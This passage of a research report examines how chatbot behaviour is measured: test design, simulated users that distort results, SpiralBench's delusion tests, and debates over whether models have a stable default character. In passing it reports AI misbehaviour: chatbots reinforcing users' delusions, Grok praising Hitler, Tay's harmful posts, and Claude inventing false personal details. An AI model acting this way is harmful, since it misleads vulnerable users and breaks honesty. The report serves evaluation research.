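A tester who used only the plain opening would report 2.5, but the average across the full table is 3.5. The table also shows that style matters much more than the choice of account. To compare the two, the tester squares the distance of each style's average from 3.5, multiplies it by the 4 replies in that average, and adds the results, which gives 4 × (2² + 1² + 3²) = 56. The same calculation for accounts, with 6 replies each, gives 6 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 3.

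Each reply differs from its cell's average by 1, so the variation between repeats is 12 × 1², or 12. The total variation is 71, of which 79 per cent comes from style, 17 per cent from repeats and 4 per cent from accounts. Random variation between replies would alone add about 2 to the figure for accounts, so a figure of 3 is no evidence that the accounts really differ.

This small table still has a weakness, because it uses only one request and one message in each style. The excited message might draw more exclamation marks because of a particular phrase. A better test would use many requests, write each one in every style, and have several people do the writing so that one person's habits don't run through all the openings. The tester can then describe each reply as a sum:

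reply = overall average + request + style + account + random variation

Haq and Saldías used a statistical model that gave each prompt its own starting level. This prevents the effect of a difficult or emotional request from being mistaken for an effect of style. A fuller model could also show whether a style's effect differs between accounts.

Testing new requests is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten of Dobariya and Kumar's runs, so the last nine added almost no information. Even when replies vary, repeats can't show how the chatbot responds to other requests.

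Suppose the number of exclamation marks per reply has a standard deviation of 3 between requests and 2 between repeats of the same request, and a tester can collect 100 replies in one style. With five requests repeated 20 times each, the standard error of the average is √(9/5 + 4/100), or about 1.4 exclamation marks. With 50 requests repeated twice each, it is √(9/50 + 4/100), or about 0.5.

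## Can a simulated user replace the human tester?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the human side of a conversation. It can replace a human tester when researchers want to compare chatbots under similar conditions. But it can't show how a chatbot behaves with people, because simulated users write differently from people and the chatbot may mirror those differences. Over a long conversation, the simulated user may also begin to mirror the chatbot.

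### Why researchers simulate users

Simulated users are cheap. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, generated more than 650 conversations between language models for about $100. By contrast, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, expected each human participant to spend 35 to 40 minutes on four customer-service tasks.

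Simulated users also make a test easier to repeat. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user for every chatbot it tests, with the same instructions each time, so a human tester's mood or long-standing habits can't affect the messages.

A researcher still has to decide how the simulated user writes. ImpactBench's instructions encourage brief messages, and its software adds variations in typing. These choices replace the tester's own habits with the researcher's idea of how users write. But the choices are recorded, so other researchers can change them and see whether the results change.

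Without careful instructions, a simulated user may write much like a chatbot. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health, the simulated users wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. A chatbot that mirrored them would have seemed more formal and effusive than it is with most people.

### When both sides are language models

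Kandra and colleagues studied whether models adapt to each other's grammar. They made 17 agents from GPT-4o by telling each to use a different style, such as poetic, blunt or hesitant. Each pair of agents then discussed what makes a day a good day, which produced 136 conversations. Twelve got stuck in repeating patterns, so the researchers analysed the other 124.

Like Eberstadt, they looked for shared grammatical rules. They compared the first 49 per cent of each conversation with the last 49 per cent, leaving out the middle so that immediate repetition would not count as lasting change. When one agent used a rule in the second part, they checked whether the other agent had used it in the first part. They then made the same check against the first part of an unrelated conversation.

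For a grammar rule of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22 per cent higher within the same conversation. The same method gave about 26 per cent for 650 telephone calls between people. GPT-4o therefore adapted its grammar to its partner about as much as people did, without being instructed to.

To see when this happened, Kandra and colleagues ran 520 more conversations between two of the agents, one smooth and reassuring and the other analytical. They dropped 14 that got stuck and compared the agents' grammar in successive 200-word sections. The two agents' grammar grew more alike throughout, fastest at the start.

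The second experiment has a weakness that the first largely avoids. Both agents were GPT-4o, so they could have become more alike by drifting from their assigned styles back to GPT-4o's usual one. In the first experiment, a general drift like that would also have increased matches with unrelated conversations.

Other work suggests that assigned roles do fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. If a simulated user drifts from its role in this way, the chatbot being tested is talking to something that sounds more and more like another chatbot.

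In a long test, a simulated user that mirrors also sends each chatbot different messages. In the exclamation-mark model, suppose two chatbots have defaults of 8 and 2, the simulated user has a habit of 10, and all three mirror with a strength of 0.4. The simulated user settles at about 9.4 exclamation marks with the first chatbot and 7.7 with the second. The chatbots' replies settle at about 8.6 and 4.3, a difference of 4.3.

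If both chatbots had received 10 exclamation marks every time, the difference would have been 3.6. The simulated user's adaptation added the other 0.7. Here it happens to bring the result closer to the true difference of 6, but a tester who believes both chatbots received the same messages will misread the result.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the chatbot for all of them. Seshadri and colleagues used retail tasks from the same benchmark, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In their study, GPT-4o was both the chatbot and the simulated user.

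Two other studies started from records of real behaviour. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models predict the actions of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, from three months of their activity. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had disagreed or agreed with a view the user had stated, and compared the user's real next message with a simulated one.

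| Measure | Study | People | Simulated users | Likely error in the measured default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% | Replies too long and formal |
| Messages with polite words | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% | Replies too polite |
| Messages with polite words | Seshadri and colleagues | 19.9% | 39.2% | Replies too polite |
| Variation within one user, relative to variation between users | Chen, Xu and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.70 to 0.87 | Range of replies too narrow |
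| Pushback after the chatbot disagrees | Huang | 20.5% | 27.1% | Chatbot under too much pressure |
| Pushback after the chatbot agrees | Huang | 8.2% | 27.1% | Shared errors corrected too often |

The simulated users in the table are GPT-4o in the first three rows, several models in the fourth and GPT-6 Luna in the last two. The final column is an inference from what is known about mirroring, except for politeness, which Seshadri and colleagues measured. The chatbot used polite words in 52.0 per cent of its turns with simulated users and 41.1 per cent with people. A tester who relied on simulation would have overestimated the share of polite turns by about 11 percentage points.

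Mirroring probably explains part of that gap, but the simulated users also asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their turns, compared with 9.8 per cent for people. Answering more questions could itself require more polite phrases.

Simulated users' shortage of very short messages is easy to overlook because their average message length can still match people's. Those in *Lost in Simulation* averaged 13.4 words per turn, within the range of 11.2 to 14.8 for the different human groups. But a chatbot may respond differently to a three-word message than to a full sentence, and tests with a simulator that almost never sends such short messages can't show that difference.

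Simulated users also make tasks easier. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked for them, and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns instead of eight. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, so a simulated test can overstate a chatbot's competence as well as its politeness.

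Kuaishou's real customers often expressed strong negative emotions to customer service, while the simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive. A chatbot tested only on the simulated customers could appear calm and cheerful because few of them expressed anger.

Adding more simulated users doesn't necessarily add more variety. Among real people on Kuaishou, the ratio of one person's variation over time to the variation between people was 0.29. For simulated users the ratio was close to 1, so two different users differed barely more than one user did at two different times. A tester who averages over 200 such users may get a small standard error while sampling only a narrow range of styles. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100 for its predictions, while human annotators scored 56.11 on a sample of the same tasks.

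The pushback figures seem to contradict the idea that simulated users are too agreeable. Huang counted a message as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the chatbot said, or insisted on the user's own position. Real users pushed back more than twice as often after a disagreement as after an agreement, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often after both.

Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot seemed right. When the chatbot agreed with a view that another model judged incorrect, Luna objected 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for real users. One user believed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, refuted it.

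A simulator like this is poorly suited to testing whether a chatbot and a user will talk each other into a false belief, because it keeps making corrections. The chatbot would look safer in the test than it is with people who share the mistake. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since the labels came from language models, and with one of two alternative judges, Luna was about as sensitive to disagreement as real users were.

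Other simulators behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4 per cent of the chatbot's disagreements and 23.6 per cent of its agreements. It responded to the chatbot's stance much as people did, but objected about twice as often. Changing the simulator can also change the chatbot's score. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 67.0 per cent of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every simulated test.

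### Can better instructions or training make simulators realistic?

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulated user to be less polite. Seshadri and colleagues limited it to one or two polite expressions per conversation. The average gap between the chatbot's success with simulated users and its success with people shrank by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American English, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of standard American English. The comparison covered only task success, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot also became less polite.

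Broader instructions can correct one feature and distort another. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human figure of 11 per cent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and messages containing long dashes rose from 59 to 73 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for people. GPT-5-mini's overall score for human likeness fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

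Researchers can also try to make a model sound more like a user by changing its internal activations. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had a model reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction associated with being the user. When they shifted Qwen 3.5 9B's activations in that direction, its requests became shorter and more casual, and its score for sounding like a user rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5.

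In longer conversations, the same technique exaggerated the behaviour the simulator had been told to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. Jeong and colleagues also found that the model's internal signal for the user role weakened as a conversation continued, which fits the evidence that assigned roles fade.

Another approach is to train a model on real user messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the standard method, which reverses the roles in chat records so that the model learns to write the user's turns. Results have been mixed. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that UserLM, a model of this kind, was generally closer to real users' behaviour than other simulators. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 62.0 for overall resemblance to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes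 introduced itself as the agent.

The tasks may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues suspect that specialised simulators such as UserLM struggle to follow complicated role-playing instructions. They may therefore be more useful for open conversation than for playing a customer with detailed requirements. They will also reproduce the habits of the people in their training data, who may not resemble the users a tester cares about.

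*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues for simulators that were never trained as assistants. This could remove much of the excess politeness, but it might worsen mirroring, since pretrained models copied most style features more strongly than instruction-tuned ones in the sixteen-model experiment.

Showing a simulator examples of real messages doesn't necessarily fix its reactions either. Huang gave Luna real users' responses to similar disagreements and agreements. Luna's overall rate of pushback moved closer to people's, but it still pushed back about as often after agreement as after disagreement.

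### Replayed and scripted messages

A tester can avoid the simulator's style by replaying messages that a real person sent. These have realistic spelling, length and tone, and their style can't drift towards the chatbot's during the test. But the person wrote each message after reading a particular reply, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that a different reply might have led them to write something else.

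Replayed messages can also carry the influence of the model they were first written to. *TurnFlow* (2026), which tests how well chatbots keep track of a user's situation, took simulated users' messages from conversations with one model and replayed them to another. Scores rose or fell depending on which model had been in the original conversation. Real people's messages could carry the same influence, because people also respond to the replies they receive.

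The problem is worse when testers replay an earlier conversation, including another chatbot's replies, and measure only the final answer. In a role-playing test, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) kept the user's messages and the plot fixed but rewrote the character's earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after well-written replies and below it after poor ones. A tester who wants to measure a chatbot's own style should therefore let it write every reply.

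In a fully scripted test, the researcher writes all the user's messages in advance and sends the same ones to every chatbot. These messages can't adapt to a chatbot's style, so any difference between two chatbots' replies comes from the chatbots themselves and random variation. But a scripted message may not make sense in the conversation. Suppose the third message is "The second one sounds good, tell me more." If the chatbot has offered only one suggestion, or has asked a question, its next reply will show how it handles a confusing message.

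Messages that fit almost any reply reduce this risk. "What else should I consider?" works after most advice, and a new request, such as a packing list for the same trip, depends little on what came before. Testers can also read the transcripts and mark the turns where the script no longer fits. But this kind of script can't show how a chatbot responds when a user reacts to its last reply.

Using a script also affects the score. *TurnFlow* found that chatbots scored 7.0 points higher when fixed templates supplied the user's information than when a live simulator did. The templates never left anything out, so they made the task easier.

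A compromise is to use a real person's opening message and simulate the user's later turns. The chatbot's first reply is then a response to human writing, and testers can analyse it separately from the later replies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this approach among other designs.

### SpiralBench

SpiralBench, created by the AI researcher Sam Paech, uses a simulated user to test whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. Each of its 30 conversations starts with a preset message on a subject such as mania, conspiracies or AI consciousness. Kimi K2 then plays the user for the rest of the 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades the chatbot's replies for nine behaviours, including flattery, pushback and reinforcing delusions.

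Kirgis and colleagues used Kimi K2 as the simulated user in their own version of the test, and they reprint its instructions. It plays a trusting "seeker" who writes in lower case and is willing to be led into delusional thinking, but does not start it. Expecting mirroring, the researchers warn Kimi K2 that the chatbot will tend to write long messages of similar length, and tell it to resist copying them. They also forbid it to end the conversation, whereas a real user might do so out of boredom or to go to bed.

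In the original results, GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder. A gap that large is good evidence that the models respond differently to this kind of user, at least through the API. It doesn't show how often any of them would reinforce a delusion in ordinary use, because the test contains no ordinary users and nobody has matched its simulated seeker to real conversations.

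The result may also depend on the simulated user's personality. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on SpiralBench but well in a separate test with different simulated users. It concludes that Claude was susceptible to SpiralBench's type of persona, although other differences between the two tests could also have contributed.

Simulated users can also behave in ways that no person would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, Kimi K2, playing the user, said it was calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then at the hospital, and it kept chatting the whole time. Its instructions had told it not to pretend to do things in the real world. GPT-5 responded positively and carried on, so part of that transcript shows how GPT-5 reacts to an impossible story.

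Only the first reply in each conversation counts as default behaviour, defined as a response to a stated opening. Every later reply also depends on what Kimi K2 wrote, which depends on the chatbot's earlier replies. A tester could measure how much the simulator matters by running the same 30 openings with a second simulator and with a fixed script. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people also complete a subset of the tasks, to check whether the chatbots still rank in the same order.

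## Does a chatbot have one default to find?

Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot has a single default. The mirror view holds that a chatbot mostly reflects the person talking to it. The stable-character view holds that training gives it a character that persists whatever the user writes. The thin-character view holds that training only partly determines its character and the context determines the rest. Experiments from 2026 show that models have tendencies of their own, but that small changes in context alter many of them. The dispute also continues because people use the word "default" for three different quantities.

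### Does the chatbot only reflect its interviewer?

In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski suggested that language models might mirror their interviewers, so that each interview reveals more about the interviewer than about the model. He was discussing three interviews that had led to very different conclusions about the models' intelligence. In Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Mirrors Its Users to Appear Intelligent*, he says that when he talks to ChatGPT, another neuroscientist seems to be talking back.

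Sejnowski asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. If the user first told it to answer "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did so. GPT-3 was following the premise of the question, but that doesn't mean it was mirroring Sejnowski, since anyone who typed the same words would have had the same chance of getting that answer. Sejnowski's paper also covers Google's LaMDA, so differences between the models may have contributed to the different conclusions.

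In the exclamation-mark model, a perfect mirror has *a* = 1, and its default has no effect on the reply. Two perfect mirrors would therefore answer the same message alike, but real chatbots don't. For example, the two ChatGPT models that Pu and colleagues tested in the app received the same words from patients and differed sharply in their use of emoji, though their system prompts may also have differed. The mirror view can therefore be right about particular features, but not about everything a chatbot does.

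### Does training give it a stable character?

Some developers train their models for character. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) lists traits the company associates with admirable people, such as curiosity about the world and telling the truth without being unkind. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from RLHF Book, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude 3 was the first model to receive "character training". The lecture also notes that Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles used in training, does not describe how the finished model behaves.

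Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the user talks to something like a character in a story the model is writing. This could explain why chatbots sometimes invent human details about themselves. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

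Guive Assadi uses similar inventions as evidence in *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*. He collected false autobiographical claims by Claude from his own chats and from Twitter, and asked it about its tastes. Claude sometimes claimed to have a Japanese wife, and in many chats it suggested the same Berkeley café as the setting for a scene. Its favourite books included *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *The Remains of the Day*. The answers varied between attempts, but most fit what Assadi calls an idealised liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley.

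He thinks this happens because unrelated traits go together in human writing. People who write about "human flourishing" tend to come from a particular social group, so a model trained on that phrase may also pick up the group's taste in books and beer, even if nobody at the company chose it.

Assadi lives in Berkeley himself, and a reader suggested that Claude had recognised his background from his prose and adapted to it. Assadi agreed that Claude mirrors its users, probably more in its invented life stories than in its tastes, but he thought this explained only part of the pattern. He had asked about books in neutral, professional English, and people from other places had posted similar inventions. But when he asked in French, the answer was quite different.

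He also gave Claude descriptions of different places. Claude consistently said it had spent time in the area when given a scene he had written, set on the Californian coast, but never when given a passage from a book about a nature reserve in Mongolia. If Claude adopted whatever background a text suggested, it should have claimed to have spent time in both places. But the two passages also had different authors and genres, so a fairer test would change only the place names in one passage.

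*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested tastes on a larger scale by asking each model to name one tree, one fruit, one cheese and so on, with no system prompt. The models' answers mostly matched, and "oak" made up 94 per cent of the answers for trees. But in 144 cases a model repeatedly gave a less common answer, such as Claude Fable 5's "gouda" for cheese. When Parikh repeated these prompts 20 times, the model typically gave its unusual answer about 90 per cent of the time. Every model had received the same prompts, so these habits came from the models.

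Parikh then asked for the answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. This significantly changed 76 of the 144 habits (53 per cent), mostly towards the answer other models gave. It also created new habits. Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain chat, but always did in JSON. A model's answers can therefore be repeatable and still depend on a formatting instruction.

### Is the character too thin to measure?

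In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argues that developers left the assistant character badly underspecified. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* illustrates the problem with an actor who has to play a "helpful, honest, harmless AI assistant" without knowing whether to sound robotic or sarcastic. The model has to fill such gaps itself, partly from what people have written about chatbots.

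In the discussion after the essay, a commenter suggested that Anthropic checks Claude's training replies against a rich description of its character, which may have made Claude more coherent than other assistants. In reply, nostalgebraist called this the right basic approach but wanted Anthropic to take it further, partly because a well-written character would refuse requests predictably. Users currently have to try a request to find out whether the model will play "Claude" as someone who refuses it.

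Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, objects that people also change character with the situation, such as when they switch between ways of speaking. If so, variation alone doesn't prove that a chatbot lacks a character, because it may vary in a consistent way. For example, Claude's 2025 system prompts applied the same emoji rule to everyone, although the number of emoji Claude used under it depended on the user.

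Personality tests have given some support both for and against the idea that a chatbot has one default. Greg Serapio-García, who helped develop a personality test for language models, told Communications of the ACM that it was difficult to say whether chatbots have "a default core personality", because their answers depend on the prompt. Adding "I'm a bit shy" to the prompt changed the extraversion score of PaLM, a Google model.

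Instruction tuning made PaLM's personality-test scores much more consistent. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to questions about one trait agree and has a maximum of 1. For conscientiousness, it was −0.55 in a pretrained version of PaLM and 0.96 in an instruction-tuned version of the same size. An article from St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, describes a later study of 18 models. Larger instruction-tuned models had reliable profiles, but the researchers could still use prompts to move each trait through nine levels.

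A consistent score may not measure personality. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 instruction-tuned models and concluded that response bias, rather than personality, drove their answers. For example, a model that tends to agree with any statement will look consistently extraverted if every extraversion item resembles "I enjoy parties", but will give contradictory answers if half resemble "I prefer to be alone". In the study, the share of items on which trait and bias would lead to opposite answers almost entirely predicted how reliable a test appeared.

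The tendency to agree is still a habit of the model, so it counts more against calling the score a personality than against the existence of a default. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that answers to repeated questionnaires contained stable information about which model had given them, although models were harder to identify across languages than within one. Fedorinina and colleagues found that chatbots' personality scores were more stable than their scores for psychological symptoms.

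The software around a model can also change its score. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, found very little variation when they repeated a personality questionnaire under neutral conditions. They then told the models to answer as if they were somewhere specific, such as in a bar or at home. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score, which has a maximum of 60, typically fell by about 2 points in some of these places. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. The instructions amounted to a request for role-play, so the experiment can't show what happens when a user merely mentions being in a bar.

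Explicit instructions can hide most of the differences between models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the choice of model less than 3 per cent. These shares depend on how much the personas differed, and more extreme personas would make the model's share even smaller.

### What moves a model away from its default, and what brings it back?

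*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a default persona inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Earlier work on "persona vectors" had linked individual character traits to directions in a model's internal activations. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, recorded its average activations for each role, and compared them with those from its ordinary replies.

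In all three models, roles varied mainly along a range from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to practical ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was almost at the practical end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant and used it to measure how far a reply had moved from the default persona.

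In conversations with simulated users, the models stayed close to the default when discussing coding or writing, but moved away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. A reply's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position. The message explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one.

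That fits part of the mirror view, but the axis measures how assistant-like a reply is, not how closely it resembles the user's writing. Each model had an identifiable default persona, which supports the stable-character view, but ordinary conversation could move the model away from that persona, which supports the thin-character view. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

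Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether models return to their default after an instruction moves them away from it. They told three models to be sarcastic or cold, then sent them 100 scripted conversations of 100 user messages each. Another model rated each reply on 7-point scales for qualities such as empathy and inappropriateness. The table shows how far, on average, these ratings were from the same model's ratings without a style instruction.

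| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Every model moved back towards its default, although Gemini stayed almost as sarcastic as it had been at the start. Either a stable character or mirroring could explain this. The user's messages were the same whichever style the model had been assigned, so a chatbot that copied the user's ordinary tone would also lose its sarcasm. Replaying the scripts with a sarcastic user would help separate the two explanations. The software also kept only a moving window of each long conversation in the model's context. If the style instruction ever dropped out of that window, the result would mean much less.

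### Three quantities called the default

The three views often concern different quantities. One is the chatbot's behaviour in an empty session with stated opening messages, which this report uses as its working definition. Another is its average behaviour across real users, with their memories, habits and requests. The last is whatever stays constant across users and opening messages.

Parikh's fruit question shows how these can differ. In plain chat, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both answered "mango" 20 times out of 20. In JSON, Terra answered "apple" every time, while Fable 5 answered "mango" 19 times. Suppose 30 per cent of real requests ask for JSON and nothing else about the users affects the answer.

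| Meaning of "default" | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty session, plain chat opening | Mango, 100% | Mango, 100% |
| Average across real requests | Mango, 70%; apple, 30% | Mango, 98.5% |
| Constant across both formats | No particular fruit | Mango, almost always |

A tester who used only the plain opening would conclude that the models had the same default. That would be correct for that opening, but wrong for the other two meanings of "default".

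To compare two versions of a model, a tester should use empty sessions and the same opening messages, so that changes in the users aren't mistaken for changes in the model. The result applies only to those messages, so they should include the formats and styles that matter.

Estimating a chatbot's harm to the public requires measuring its behaviour across real users, including rare cases. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations and 10 per cent of conversations with people in crisis, who account for 1 per cent of all conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it will give about 20 harmful replies, half of them to people in crisis. A test with only ordinary openings would predict about 10 and miss the group at greatest risk.

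A description of a chatbot's character should rest on what stays constant, and a tester can find that only by varying the users, languages, formats and subjects. The claim that Fable 5 likes mango still holds after one change of format, but the same claim about Terra does not. If the replies vary, the tester can still describe a stable pattern, such as the chatbot using emoji only after the user does.

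### Should tests be controlled or realistic?

Wang and colleagues, who ran the field study of 800 users, argue that stateless tests mislead because real users have a history with the chatbot. A test might find an educational chatbot safe for children, but the chatbot could behave differently after many conversations with a child. They also point to Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which began producing harmful posts within hours of its public launch in 2016.

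Observing real use can reveal a problem without showing whether the model or the user caused it. In July 2025, the version of Grok that answers posts on X praised Hitler, while the chatbot on xAI's website did not change in the same way, according to Understanding AI. This suggests that something about the version on X was responsible, but that version had both new instructions and a live feed of users' posts. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to change one and hold the other fixed. Reani and colleagues similarly used fixed user scripts so that differences between the styles could not come from different user messages.

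Often a behaviour results from the combination of model and user. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies to 1 per cent of neutral messages, and leading messages raise the rate to 20 per cent for one and 2 per cent for the other. Someone who tested only neutral messages would find the chatbots equally safe, while someone who read transcripts of real use might blame the harmful replies entirely on users who send leading messages. Sending both kinds of message to both chatbots would show that one is much easier to lead.

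Researchers can add a known profile or conversation history to a controlled session, keep everything else fixed and measure how the chatbot's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues recommend simulated users of this kind for benchmark tests, and suggest checking them against data from real accounts.

Even Wang and colleagues' field study did not measure average behaviour across real users, because its fixed prompts removed the participants' own wording and therefore most of the style mirroring it would normally cause. They acknowledge that such studies fall short of authentic use, and ask companies to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution. To estimate average behaviour, researchers would also need realistic samples of how people write, and would have to weight each combination of profile and writing style by how common it is.
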